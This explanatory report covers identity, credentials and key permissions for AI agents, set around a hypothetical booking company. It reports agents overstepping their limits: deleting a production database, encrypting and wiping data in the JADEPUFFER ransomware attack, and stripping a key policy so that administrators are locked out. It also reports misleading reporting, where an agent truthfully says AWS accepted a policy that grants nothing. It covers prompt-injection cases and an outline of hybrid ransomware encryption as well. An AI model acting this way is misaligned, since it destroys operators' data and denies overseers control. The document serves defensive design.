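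The approach is harder to use between companies. When the booking company's agent sends a request to a hotel, the hotel has no reason to trust the booking company's login service until the two firms arrange it, and a firm that deals with thousands of hotels can't set up each arrangement by hand.

Ramil and colleagues go further, arguing that central issuing suits agents badly anywhere. They write that it depends on a trusted registrar and a single, lasting party to register, whereas people can copy, split and retire agents in moments, on platforms that don't trust one another. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) makes a more practical case to NIST, arguing that OAuth and SPIFFE don't fully support permissions that an agent can carry between organisations, chains of delegation or offline checks, and that verifiable credentials could fill those gaps. SpruceID, which sells verifiable-credential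 software, also objects that the Model Context Protocol's use of OAuth requires a person to approve each new connection.

The argument about speed is weak inside a company. SPIFFE already identifies large numbers of short-lived programs, and the company's own systems trust it as a registrar. ID-JAG also removes many of the approval screens that SpruceID objects to. The argument is much stronger in the open market that Ramil and colleagues assume, where there is no trusted intermediary. Even with verifiable credentials, though, the hotel still faces the hard question of whether to trust whoever signed them.

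Decentralized identity also raises a custody problem. Its supporters often call it self-sovereign, because the holder of the private key controls the identifier and no authority can take it away. That is the attraction for a person. But if an agent alone controls its identifier, the operator could revoke the credentials it had issued to the agent but could not replace the agent's key or retire the identifier. The operator should keep those powers, and the web standard permits this by allowing someone other than the identifier's subject to control it. SpruceID is enthusiastic about decentralized identifiers but closer to the enterprise side on custody, since it recommends that the owning organisation manage agents' keys centrally, with human oversight.

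Privacy complicates both approaches. Flanagan worries that services could use agents' identifiers to link one person's activities across many sites, and an agent's requests can reveal more than browsing does. A flight search might disclose a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the traveller's employer doesn't know about. SpruceID's answer is to use a different identifier with each service and to disclose only the facts that service needs. This helps, but it makes it harder to piece together what an agent did across services when something goes wrong.

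The booking company should issue its own identities because its agent runs on the company's servers and works with a few suppliers. It would have reason to reconsider if hotels' agents began negotiating with it directly.

### Copies of one agent

The question of which agent did something can have several correct answers. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained weights), the agent (a model with particular instructions and tools), and the workload (one running copy). A thousand workloads can run the same agent. At a November 2026 meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards, participants discussed the same confusion in OAuth. Flanagan reports that people have not always been precise about whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or one running instance of it.

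Suppose the booking company runs five copies of its agent, and one wrongly cancels 30 bookings. All five match the same registered description, so SPIFFE gives them the same name. The IT manager can't tell from the gateway's log which copy cancelled the bookings, so he or she has to stop all five. To prevent this, the company can register a separate name for each copy, or log the serial number of the certificate that each one uses. Both methods fail if someone copies a running agent together with its private key. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to hardware.

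When agents deal with strangers, the danger is instead that one owner can give a thousand copies of an agent a thousand valid identities, then have them post reviews or place bids as if they were independent parties. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Decentralized identifiers make it cheap, and Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register them at negligible cost.

The proposed defence adds a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour and a link to a responsible person. The model fingerprint will not distinguish two clones, and the behaviour record may not either, since clones have the same weights and are run in much the same way. The link to a person is more useful because a marketplace can count a thousand agents with the same owner as one bidder, though it then has to check that the owners are real and separate people.

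### A valid identity and bad conduct

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a genuine token, and Railway's systems correctly recognised it. Giving the agent its own identity would have made the deletion easier to trace, but preventing it would have required narrower permissions.

This gap is wider for language models than for ordinary software. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so even a credential that correctly identifies an agent leaves its next action uncertain. A prompt injection can also change an agent's goals mid-task while its certificate stays valid. SPIFFE would not detect this, because the right program is still running on the right machine.

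Otsuka and colleagues respond by defining an agent's identity as a continuing match between what its operator declares it to be and what observers see it do. That match is a reasonable goal for monitoring, but it is too strict a definition of identity. If an agent lost its identity whenever it misbehaved, an investigator would be unable to tell from the log which agent had acted.

### Chains of delegation

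Agents also delegate to other agents. The company's agent might have a smaller agent find a free room, and that agent might contact a hotel's agent. Each step should narrow the authority it passes on. If A₀ is the set of actions the clerk may take, A₁ the set the clerk delegates to the company's agent and A₂ the set that agent delegates further, then A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂. The clerk may change any booking, the company's agent may change this one, and the smaller agent may only look up free rooms.

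Token exchange can record such a chain by nesting one actor inside another. But the standard requires a service to base its decision only on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The standard also doesn't require each new token to permit less than the last, so the authorization server has to apply that rule. Darinor describes the result as a delegation chain that nobody enforces yet, and Otsuka and colleagues call the lack of a deployed standard for checking long chains the central gap in accountability. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one attempt to carry the original limits through every step.

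One agent that nobody can verify makes every later step in the chain less trustworthy. Suppose the smaller agent uses an outside translation agent, which logs in with an API key shared by all its customers. The translation agent tells the hotel's agent that a clerk at the booking company wants to cancel a reservation. The hotel's agent can confirm that the message came from someone with the shared key, but it can't confirm that a clerk asked for the cancellation. Even if every later agent has a valid certificate, their signatures only prove that they passed the message on, and add no evidence that the clerk sent it.

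A careful service therefore gives such a request no more authority than it would give the unverifiable agent acting alone. The hotel would probably answer questions about available rooms but refuse the cancellation until the booking company confirms it directly.

### Retiring the old identity

The database's master key still depends on the agent's old AWS identity, even after the new identities work. Before deleting the old identity, the IT manager should use it to add named people to the key's policy, then check that those people can open and change the policy.

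## Setting an agent's permissions in the secrets manager

Once named people can change the master key's policy, the booking company can decide what its agent may do with that key and the 60 secrets. For each secret, the company can either let the agent read the value or have other software use it for the agent.

If the agent never receives the payment key, it has no copy to leak. The IT manager can also end the agent's access by changing a permission, without replacing the key.

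### Credential brokers

A credential broker, or proxy, stands between an agent and a service and adds the credential to a request after it leaves the agent. A refund would go like this.

1. The agent writes a refund request without a payment key and sends it to the broker under its own identity.
2. The broker checks that this agent may make this request.
3. The broker fetches the payment key from the secrets manager, adds it to the request and forwards the request to the payment company.
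4. The broker removes any credential from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) calls this credential separation and describes two research systems that do it. MiniScope relays an agent's requests during a session without exposing a reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and a custodian program checks the approval and carries out the operation itself. SUDP is stricter because the agent can't change the amount of a refund after the user has approved it.

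The broker has to run where the agent can't alter it. The booking company's agent manages the servers, so the IT manager should put the broker on a machine that the agent can't log in to. Otherwise a misled agent could read the keys from the broker or switch off its checks. A broker is also an attractive target for attackers because it can read many keys. If it fails, the agent loses access to every service behind it.

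Hiding a credential from an agent does not prevent the agent from making harmful requests. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a broker with no rules about requests, the agent could have asked for the same deletion, and the broker would have added the token to the request. An attacker can also cause a harmful request without giving the agent instructions. Kim and colleagues describe attacks that plant false data, such as a wrong value in a payment, which the agent then uses in an otherwise normal task.

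The broker therefore needs rules about operations as well as identities. The booking company's broker sends refunds only to the card that paid for the booking, and allows up to €200 per refund and €1,000 a day without human approval. A misled agent could still waste €1,000 a day, although the money would go to the company's own customers.

A person has to approve any refund above those limits. Zhou and Zhang point out that circumstances can change while an approved action waits in a queue, and that a retry can repeat an action whose outcome is unknown. So an approval should expire within minutes and work only once.

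### The Agent Authenticator

A broker still stores bearer secrets that a thief could use. *Agent Authenticator*, an independent researcher's design from November 2026, replaces them with signing keys that cannot leave secure hardware. It starts from five incidents in 2025 and 2026 and finds four classes of failure:

- Credentials sit where the agent and other programs on the machine can read them, and they work from anywhere ("ambient bearer secrets").
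- Safeguards run inside the agent, so text that misleads the agent can also disable them ("in-agent controls").
- Credentials allow far more than the task needs and last far longer ("over-broad scope").
- Services cannot tell an agent's actions from its user's, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it ("missing attribution").

In one of the incidents, a malicious post in a public GitHub repository led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories. The agent's single token gave it access to every repository its user could reach.

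The design borrows from passkeys, the key pairs that let people log in to websites without a password. A passkey works only on the site it was created for, and the browser checks the site, so a fake site can't fool the user. But each use requires a human gesture, such as a touch, so an agent can't use a passkey unattended.

The Agent Authenticator is a program that runs separately from the agent and signs requests for it. It creates a different key for each service, so a key for the payment company does not work at AWS. The software that launches the agent reads the service's address from the live connection and supplies it for signing. A prompt injection might send the agent to a fake payment site, but the agent has no key for that address.

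Before the agent can use a key, a person signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate specifies the key, the services and actions covered, which actions need fresh approval, when the mandate expires and whether the agent may delegate. If the agent delegates, the second agent's mandate must be narrower. Each request then goes through these steps.

1. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate.
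2. If the action needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone, and the person signs it with their passkey. The signature covers that one action, so the agent can't reuse it.
3. The authenticator signs the request, including a one-time challenge from the service and a counter that rises with every signature.
4. The service checks the signatures, the mandate and the counter, then issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key.

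The counter helps the service detect copied keys. If two copies are in use, one will eventually send a number the service has already passed, and the service then revokes the credential.

Services also need to know how well the hardware protects a key, without studying every manufacturer's format. The design gives them four assurance levels.

| Level | Protection of the key |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Ordinary software |
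| AL1 | The operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or a cloud identity alone |
| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, on a machine whose other software is not isolated |
| AL3 | A sealed area of the processor that also isolates the agent's code |

A payment company could demand AL2 and human approval for large refunds, for example.

The authenticator writes a record whenever it signs or refuses a request. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so altering an old record breaks the chain. Every signed request also carries the latest hash, which gives the services that receive it their own evidence of what the chain contained. An administrator can still stop the authenticator, but this leaves a visible gap in the records. The authenticator cannot directly observe actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file.

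Nobody has built a full Agent Authenticator, so there are no measurements of its speed, security or ease of use. According to the paper, the design would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two, but this judgment is based on incident reports and hasn't been tested. One of the three is the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread by publishing infected software packages. The design would block it only if a person had to approve every publication and noticed the bad ones. On desktop computers, most operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check that someone with administrator access could defeat.

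No person can read or copy these keys, but the agent doesn't have sole custody of them. They are only for signing, an administrator can revoke them, and if the hardware fails, a person can register a new key and sign a new mandate. The same arrangement would be dangerous for a key that encrypts data.

### Permissions in AWS Key Management Service

AWS's default key policy includes a statement that gives the whole account power over the key. This statement also lets the company control the key through IAM, the permission system for everything else in the account. Without it, IAM policies can deny access to the key but can't allow it.

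The account statement protects against lockout because it covers the root user, which nobody can delete without closing the account. But it may also let anyone who can write IAM policies give themselves access to the key. AWS's *Least-privilege permissions* advises limiting who can create and attach those policies. An agent that manages servers can often do both already, since new servers need permissions too, and the IT manager should remove that ability.

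AWS's *RBAC for Amazon KMS* recommends keeping key users and key administrators separate, but the separation is easy to lose. Administrators can rewrite the policy or edit the tags that determine access under some policies. The console's default policy also uses wildcards for many of the administrators' permissions, so they can immediately use any new AWS operation that matches a wildcard. An agent's permissions should name each operation instead of using wildcards.

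The booking company's agent needs the master key only when it attaches the database disk. An AWS policy can restrict a key to requests that come through a particular service and to data with a particular encryption context, a label bound to the data at encryption. The company can therefore let the agent attach that disk without letting it decrypt other data directly.

AWS offers grants for temporary access. A grant gives one recipient permission to perform chosen operations with one key, and deleting it doesn't require editing any policy. According to AWS's *Retiring and revoking grants*, key administrators can revoke a grant, and its recipient can give it up if the grant allows this. The recipient may still be able to use the key until the deletion takes effect, which usually happens within seconds but can take several minutes.

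Permission to create grants is nearly as powerful as permission to edit the key policy. An agent that gets this permission from a policy can let others perform operations it isn't allowed to perform itself, including someone in another company's AWS account. An agent that gets it from a grant can pass on only what that grant gave it. A condition in the default policy reduces the risk by letting ordinary key users create grants only for AWS services. An auditor has to list grants separately because they don't appear in the key policy. One key can have up to 50,000 of them.

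AWS waits 30 days before deleting a master key unless someone chooses a shorter period. During that time the key doesn't work, and an administrator can set an alarm for any attempt to use it. At the booking company this alarm might not go off, because the server doesn't need the master key while the disk stays attached. If the disk stayed attached for the full 30 days, AWS would delete the key before any request for it had failed.

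The IT manager should therefore set an alarm that goes off when someone schedules a key for deletion. AWS records this event in CloudTrail, its log of account activity. AWS also suggests requiring a second login factor, such as a code from a device, before a deletion. If one person keeps the password and another keeps the device, neither can delete the key alone.

### Permissions in HashiCorp Vault

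The booking company keeps its 60 secrets in Vault, HashiCorp's secrets manager. *Policies*, from HashiCorp, explains that every secret and setting in Vault has a path, like a file, and that a policy lists what its holder may do at each path. Vault refuses any request that no policy allows. The broker's policy needs one line, which lets the broker read the path where the agent's payment key is stored.

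The names of these permissions can mislead. An agent with read-only access to Vault could create working database logins, because requesting a new login has the same technical form as reading a file and so needs only the "read" permission. "Deny" overrides every other permission at the same path, but Vault applies only the most specific matching path, so a narrow "read" rule takes precedence over a broad "deny".

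When a program logs in, Vault gives it a token with policies attached. Nobody can change which policies an existing token has, but Vault rereads their contents each time the program uses the token. If the IT manager tightens the agent's policy, the change applies to its next request. The same is true if an agent is able to edit its own policy and gives itself new powers. HashiCorp's *Token authentication* adds that a token can be limited to a single use, and that revoking a token also revokes every token created from it. The manager can therefore revoke an agent's token to cut off both the agent and any helpers it created tokens for.

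Vault requires an extra permission called "sudo" for some sensitive paths, including those for login methods and audit logs. HashiCorp's list of these paths doesn't include the ones for policies, so an agent with ordinary permission to update policies can rewrite them without sudo.

#### Unseal keys and root tokens

Vault encrypts the data it stores and starts up "sealed", which means it can't decrypt that data. HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* describes three layers of keys. An encryption key protects the data, a root key protects the encryption key, and an unseal key protects the root key. By default, Vault splits the unseal key into shares, and a set number of people must enter theirs after every restart. One person with root privileges can seal Vault again, which is useful during a break-in.

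Many operators use auto-unseal to avoid entering key shares by hand when Vault restarts, sometimes in the middle of the night. A key management service such as AWS's then decrypts the root key at startup. People hold recovery keys instead, which authorise certain sensitive operations but, HashiCorp warns, cannot decrypt the root key. If an agent deleted the AWS key that unseals Vault, the recovery keys could not unseal it, and the company could lose access to all 60 secrets at the next restart. The AWS key therefore needs at least as much protection as the database's master key.

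A root token can do anything in Vault. HashiCorp lists three ways to get one: setting up Vault for the first time, using another root token, or having enough unseal key holders generate one together. It recommends revoking the first root token after setup. According to HashiCorp's *Generate root tokens using unseal keys*, the key holders can make another in an emergency without logging in, as long as Vault is unsealed.

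Whoever initializes Vault receives the first root token and the unseal or recovery keys. If the agent does the whole installation, it receives them all. A person should run the initialization command and hand out the key shares, even if the agent does the rest.

#### Audit logs

A new Vault server keeps no audit log until someone with root access turns one on. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* explains that Vault then records almost every request and reply, and replaces most text with a keyed hash so the log doesn't expose secrets. An investigator can hash a leaked password the same way and search the log for the result.

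Vault refuses all requests if it can't write to at least one of its logs. This stops an intruder from working unrecorded, but it also means a full disk can halt the company's systems. HashiCorp therefore recommends at least two logs. A second log doesn't help if the first hangs instead of failing, because Vault waits for the first to respond.

The documentation for version 1.17 lists some operations that aren't logged, including sealing, unsealing and replacing the unseal keys. Enough key holders must agree to replace those keys, so an agent can't do it alone unless it has their shares. The key holders should still keep their own written record.

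### How an agent can lock everyone out

Suppose the company had made its agent a key administrator at AWS and asked it to reduce unnecessary permissions. No attacker is involved.

1. The agent reads the master key's policy and finds a statement that gives the whole account every permission. This looks like exactly the kind of broad access that security guides warn about, so the agent deletes the statement.
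2. The agent sees in the log that the IT manager and the director haven't touched the key for a year, and removes them too.
3. The agent submits the new policy. AWS checks that the agent, which made the request, can change the policy again. It can, so AWS accepts the change.
4. The IT manager tries to open the policy the next day, and AWS denies access. The director's root login fails too.

AWS's manual page for the *put_key_policy* command describes an option that skips the check in step 3. An agent that used this option could remove itself as well, leaving nobody in control of the key.

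The same manual page describes a less obvious route. A policy statement that lacks its list of actions has no effect. AWS's web console reports this as an error, but the command a program would use succeeds anyway. An agent could add a statement for the IT manager, leave out the actions and truthfully report that AWS had accepted the policy. Someone should therefore log in as the IT manager and confirm that the access works.

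People lock themselves out this way even without agents. In *Unable to delete KMS customer managed key*, a thread on AWS's question site, a customer couldn't delete a key with either an administrator role or the root login. The answer was to contact AWS support, and the customer expected to need a paid support plan first. For a key that protects live data, waiting for support could be much worse than an extra bill, especially if the agent had also scheduled the key for deletion in seven days, because a person without access to the key can't cancel the deletion.

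One of AWS's sample security checks looks for the root user in every key policy. It is easy to run daily, but it detects a lockout only after it has happened. Denying the agent permission to edit key policies protects better. The agent can still draft a change for a person to read and submit.

An agent that can edit Vault's policies can similarly take away the administrators' permissions by emptying their policy. The change takes effect at their next request. Recovery is easier than at AWS because nobody can edit or remove Vault's root policy. As long as Vault stays unsealed, people with enough unseal keys can create a root token and restore the old policy, but this won't work if the agent set up Vault and kept those keys.

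### The booking company's permissions

The IT manager now writes permissions for the database's master key at AWS ("master") and the agent's payment key in Vault ("payment").

| Role | Read | Use | Replace | Grant | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Neither | Both, within limits | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Broker | Payment | Payment | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Finance lead | Payment | Payment | Payment | Neither | Payment |
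| IT manager | Neither | Neither | Master | Both | Master, with the director's device |
| Director, with the root login | Neither | Master | Master | Master | Master |

The agent can use the master key only to attach the database disk, and the payment key only through the broker. The finance lead creates and revokes payment keys at the payment company, and so sees each new key before storing it in Vault.

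The IT manager's power to grant permissions is the weak point, because they could give themselves the permissions to use either key, which are marked "neither". A company with 40 staff has to trust its IT manager to some extent. As a safeguard, the director receives an alert about every policy change and scheduled deletion, and can cancel a deletion with the root login.

The manager tests the permissions with three requests.

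After maintenance, the agent reattaches the database disk. AWS allows the request because it reaches the master key through AWS's disk service. The manager then has the agent try to decrypt a sample file directly with the same key, and AWS refuses.

The manager makes a test booking for €900 and writes a note in it that tells the agent to refund the full amount. The agent follows the note. Because the refund is over €200, the broker sends the finance lead the amount and the guest's dates. The finance lead refuses because the guest has already completed the stay. If the booking had cost €150, the broker would have paid the refund without anyone's approval.

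**Deleting an old key.** The manager asks the agent to cut cloud costs. The agent finds a spare key, made for this test with the same policy as the master key, and tries to schedule its deletion. AWS denies the request and logs the attempt.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a denial. The manager should therefore also check that the agent can't disable the spare key, edit its policy or tags, create a grant, change IAM policies or log in as somebody else. These tests should use a spare key because an agent that succeeded in any of them on the real one could lock the company out.

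### Approval fatigue

The main objection to relying on human sign-off is that people who approve many requests stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects, and some reports had both problems. Approving a command that runs a setup script, for example, authorises whatever the script contains. Because the paper examined only reports of problems, it doesn't show how often a careful reviewer prevented harm.

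Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described the same habit in themselves. They said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. This makes tools that learn from a user's past approvals less reliable, because a long run of approvals may show only that the user was tired. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that developers review each request less closely as the number of requests in a session grows.

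The usual remedy for reviewer fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks dangerous actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends only the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. But a sorting mistake matters more than a tired reviewer, because nobody reviews an action that the gate wrongly classes as safe.

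*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) compares several ways to reduce the number of prompts. "Always allow" settings save effort but quietly widen what the agent can do. A sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent may act freely, is safer if configured correctly. It helps less with credentials, because a refund or a deleted key takes effect outside the sandbox. Judging the risk of each action as it comes up is the only method that could offer both few prompts and high security, but the paper found no production system using it.

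Better prompts would help too. The same paper found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on one line, while the most informative displays are used for file edits and overall plans. The Agent Authenticator would prompt the approver only for actions on the mandate's list, and would show exactly what they are signing. Its designer accepts that only user studies can show whether people would read these prompts carefully.

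*From Delegation to Action Approval* also proposes making mistakes reversible, so that less depends on catching every problem beforehand. For keys, this means an agent may ask to disable a key but never to delete one.

Most of this evidence comes from programmers who face a stream of small requests. A company like this one might change its master key's policy twice a year, which is too rarely for the approver to tire of requests. The greater danger is that the approver can't read a key policy, so the request should describe the change's effect in plain words, such as "after this change, only the agent will be able to edit the policy".

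Refunds are closer to the programmers' situation. If the agent issues 40 a day and three are over €200, the finance lead can check those three carefully. If all 40 needed approval, the finance lead would probably be approving them without looking by the end of the first week. The IT manager can find out whether three is still too many by occasionally adding a test refund that the finance lead should refuse.

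## Ransomware's lessons for agents that encrypt data

The booking company's permissions cover the keys its staff know about. An agent that can run programs can also make a new key, encrypt files with it and delete the readable versions, all without needing permission from AWS or Vault. Criminals use ransomware to do this deliberately to other people's data. The files stay in place, but the victim can't read them, and the criminals offer to sell the means of decryption. They don't have to take terabytes of data, because controlling one short key is enough.

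### How one key controls all the data

Early attempts to lock victims out of their data by encrypting it failed because the key was on the victim's computer. Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, describe the One-Half virus, which slowly encrypted a hard drive but stored the key inside itself, so anyone who analyzed the virus could decrypt the drive. In a later article, also called *Cryptovirology*, they recall that the AIDS Information Trojan, an early extortion program, had the same flaw.

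Young and Yung proved that hiding the key better in the program would not help an attacker against a victim with unlimited computing power. Such a victim could work out from the program anything the attacker could, so either both could undo the damage or neither could. Real computers are limited, so with public-key encryption, a victim who finds the attacker's public key in the program still can't work out the private one.

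1. The attacker generates a key pair, puts the public key P in the program and keeps the private key S.
2. On the victim's computer, the program generates a random data key D, encrypts the files M to produce C = Encrypt(D, M), and overwrites the originals.
3. The program encrypts the data key, W = Encrypt(P, D), erases D and shows W to the victim with a ransom demand.
4. The victim pays and sends W to the attacker, who recovers D = Decrypt(S, W) and sends it back.

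This ransomware scheme is envelope encryption with the attacker's public key in place of the operator's master key. The private key never leaves the attacker, and the program makes a new data key for each victim, so one victim's key can't decrypt another's data.

Young and Yung also asked whether malware could hold data hostage without its author's help. They defined a type of program that controls a critical resource in such a way that removing the program makes the resource permanently inaccessible. They found no way to build one on a single computer. If the program contains the decryption key, the computer's owner can extract it, and if it contains only a public key, the program can't decrypt the data either.

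Their closest attempt spread the private key over a network. Each of m copies of the virus picks a secret number xᵢ and publishes yᵢ = g^(xᵢ) mod p, using the same g and p as the others. The product of the published numbers, mod p, is a public key. The matching private key is x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ, mod p − 1. No computer's owner can calculate it without the secret numbers from all the other computers.

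The single-computer argument depends on the owner being able to read everything on the machine. That isn't possible when the key is in a cloud key-management service or a sealed area of a processor, so an agent today can control a key that its operator can't see. The booking company's original key policy, which listed only the agent, accidentally came close to meeting Young and Yung's definition, although AWS support might still have restored access.

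Unlike deletion, an attacker can reverse encryption, but only with a working key. Some critics nevertheless told Young and Yung that their attack was pointless because it gave the attacker nothing beyond what deleting the hard drive would.

### The JADEPUFFER attack

On 1 July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by a language model. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) is named after the operator behind the agent.

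The agent got in through a known flaw in an internet-facing copy of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It searched that server for API keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and opened a file store that still had its default login. The real target was a separate production server running a MySQL database and Nacos, which stores settings for other software. The agent logged in to that database as root, the account with full control, and ran a short program that did four things.

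1. It generated a random key and printed it.
2. It copied the Nacos settings into a new table, encrypting each one with MySQL's own encryption function.
3. It deleted the original table and the table of earlier versions.
4. It added a table with a ransom note, a Bitcoin address and an email address.

The program encrypted 1,342 of the victim's settings but never saved the key or sent it to the attacker, so the attacker had no key to sell. The encrypted table is labeled a backup in a code comment, but nobody can open it. According to the ransom note, the encryption was 256-bit. MySQL uses 128-bit keys by default, but those are still far too long to guess.

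The agent then deleted whole databases, with a comment saying it had already backed up the data to another server. Clark found no evidence that it had copied anything there. Trend Micro's *The Signs Were There* advises investigators to treat an agent's comments as leads and check each one.

Sysdig captured more than 600 of the agent's commands. Clark mentions planted text and a "jail" that captured files, so the Langflow server was probably a decoy. The commands contained long explanations of the agent's reasoning, which people rarely write in throwaway code. When a login to a new administrator account failed, the agent took 31 seconds to find a likely cause and send commands that deleted the account and created a working one. It also acted on the planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. Together these are strong evidence that a language model chose the commands,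 because a fixed script would not have diagnosed such specific errors and a person could hardly have done so that quickly.

### The person behind the agent

Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or configuration. It also did not see the agent find the database's root password, and Clark reports that the password's origin is unknown.

Trend Micro wrote that no person had picked the target or run the tools. But ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports Clark's clarification that a person set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim. The Langflow break-in needed no credentials, so Clark may have meant the root password. By August, the show notes for *JADEPUFFER* (2026), a Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode with Clark as a guest, described the attack as "one of the first documented cases" and mentioned direction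 by a threat actor.

Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel objects to accounts that leave out the operator. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes his view that an unskilled person let the model encrypt a system without making sure that anyone stored the key. Walton is right that a person was responsible, but it is less certain that the person forgot about the key, since the agent may have been told to save it and failed to. Nobody outside the operation can tell without seeing the instructions.

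The Bitcoin address is a sample address from public documentation, and Trend Micro concludes that the model used it as a placeholder. Clark found that it is also a live wallet with 737 transactions and leaves open whether the operator controls it. Trend Micro judged the attack closer to destruction than to working extortion. That seems right whoever controls the wallet, because nobody had kept the key and the victim could not have obtained it by paying.

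### Where a printed key might survive

Clark regards the settings as unrecoverable. Judging from the code, the key might still exist in a few places, but there is no evidence that anyone has found it.

A program's printed output normally goes back to whatever started the program. An agent usually adds that output to its transcript so the model can decide what to do next. If JADEPUFFER's agent worked this way, the key could be in a transcript on the operator's computer or in the model provider's records. The victim can't easily obtain either, though the police might be able to.

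The victim's own server is a better place to look for the key. The program sent the key to the database server in the text of the MySQL command that encrypted the settings. MySQL can log every command it receives, but this log is normally off. A recording of the network traffic would also contain the key if the connection was unencrypted.

An operator whose own agent makes this mistake has a much better chance of recovering the key, because the operator controls the transcript. The IT manager should leave the session open, save the transcript and copy the database's logs before restarting anything. If the key turns up, it was stored in plain text where others may have seen it, so the company should decrypt the data and re-encrypt it under a new key.

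### ENCFORGE

The same operator returned to the same Langflow server in July with better key handling. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes ENCFORGE, a purpose-built program that looks for about 180 file types, including trained AI models and their training data. Its ransom note gives the same email address as the one in the first attack.

ENCFORGE follows Young and Yung's design. It encrypts files with 256-bit AES and encrypts the AES key with an RSA public key built into the program. Clark says in one place that each run gets a new AES key and in another that each file does, but the private key can recover the AES key either way. A separate tool generates the key pair, so the operator can make the private key before the attack and keep it elsewhere. The operator could then still decrypt the files if the agent crashed or lost its entire memory.

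The program only scans for files unless its user adds an option telling it to encrypt. It can also resume after an interruption without encrypting the same file twice. Both features would be useful in a legitimate company's encryption scripts.

Clark reports no result from the live run, and only the operator could know whether the private key still exists. The ransom note threatens to delete the key after seven days. Clark estimates that rebuilding one production AI model would cost $75,000 to $500,000. He also warns that the training data is often on the same server, where ENCFORGE would encrypt it too. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, but keeping offline copies, as it advises, is cheap and doesn't require its products.

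### Other keys that nobody could recover

People were losing keys this way long before language models could write malware. NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in June 2017, encrypted the index that a computer uses to find files on its disk. It showed each victim an identification code to send with the payment, but the code was random and unrelated to the key, so the attackers could not have used it to decrypt a disk.

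Sicarii, a ransomware service that appeared in late 2025, failed in a different way. Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026) found that it encrypts each file with its own random AES key and deletes the original. According to Computer Weekly, the security firm Halcyon found that the program also generates a new RSA key pair on the victim's computer every time it runs, encrypts with it and then discards the private key. The operators of a ransomware service should keep one private key safe on their own systems, but Sicarii's operators never receive the key they would need to decrypt the files.

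Halcyon has "moderate confidence" that Sicarii's developers may have used AI tools, which could have contributed to the error. The error is weak evidence of that, since NotPetya's developers produced an equally useless recovery system without AI. Sicarii's operator told Check Point that the group had between three and six victims and that all of them had paid. If Halcyon is right that recovery doesn't work, they paid for nothing. But the operator also called the group's first published victim "just a test", so the claim of earlier payments may be false.

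Keeping the key is not always enough to recover encrypted data. *Severe technical flaw discovered in VECT 2.0 ransomware makes decryption impossible*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, explains that VECT 2.0 splits files larger than 131 KB into four chunks and mishandles their nonces, the single-use numbers needed along with the key for decryption. These files are lost even if the victim pays, though smaller ones remain recoverable in principle. Check Point Research found the same flaw in the versions for Windows, Linux and ESXi, a system for running virtual machines.

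### Codefinger and keys that AWS does not keep

Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (January 2025) described attacks on two companies that stored files in S3, Amazon's storage service. The attacker, whom Halcyon calls Codefinger, used leaked or stolen AWS credentials to read and write files, without needing to exploit a flaw in AWS.

Codefinger used server-side encryption with customer-provided keys, or SSE-C. The customer sends a key with each request, and AWS encrypts or decrypts the file with it and discards the key. AWS logs only a keyed hash of the key, which can't be used to recover it. The attacker generated a key, stored it on their own computer and had AWS re-encrypt the victims' files with it. They also set a storage rule to delete the files within seven days.

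Codefinger kept the keys, so it could offer to sell them to the victims, which JADEPUFFER's operator could not do. AWS could not help the victims because it had never stored the keys. An honest agent could also lock a company out of its files. If someone asks the agent to encrypt them with a key that only the company controls, SSE-C fits the request exactly, but AWS will have no copy if the agent then loses the key.

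The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) notes that victims could restore their data if they had turned on versioning, which keeps the earlier version when someone overwrites a file. An agent that can delete old versions or change the rules for deleting them could remove that protection, so it should have neither permission.

AWS first responded with automatic defences. AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* reports that these defences stopped a high percentage of attempts, but also that the company can't reliably distinguish an attacker with valid credentials from a customer. AWS advised customers to use short-lived credentials, keep a second copy of critical data, watch their logs and block SSE-C if they didn't need it.

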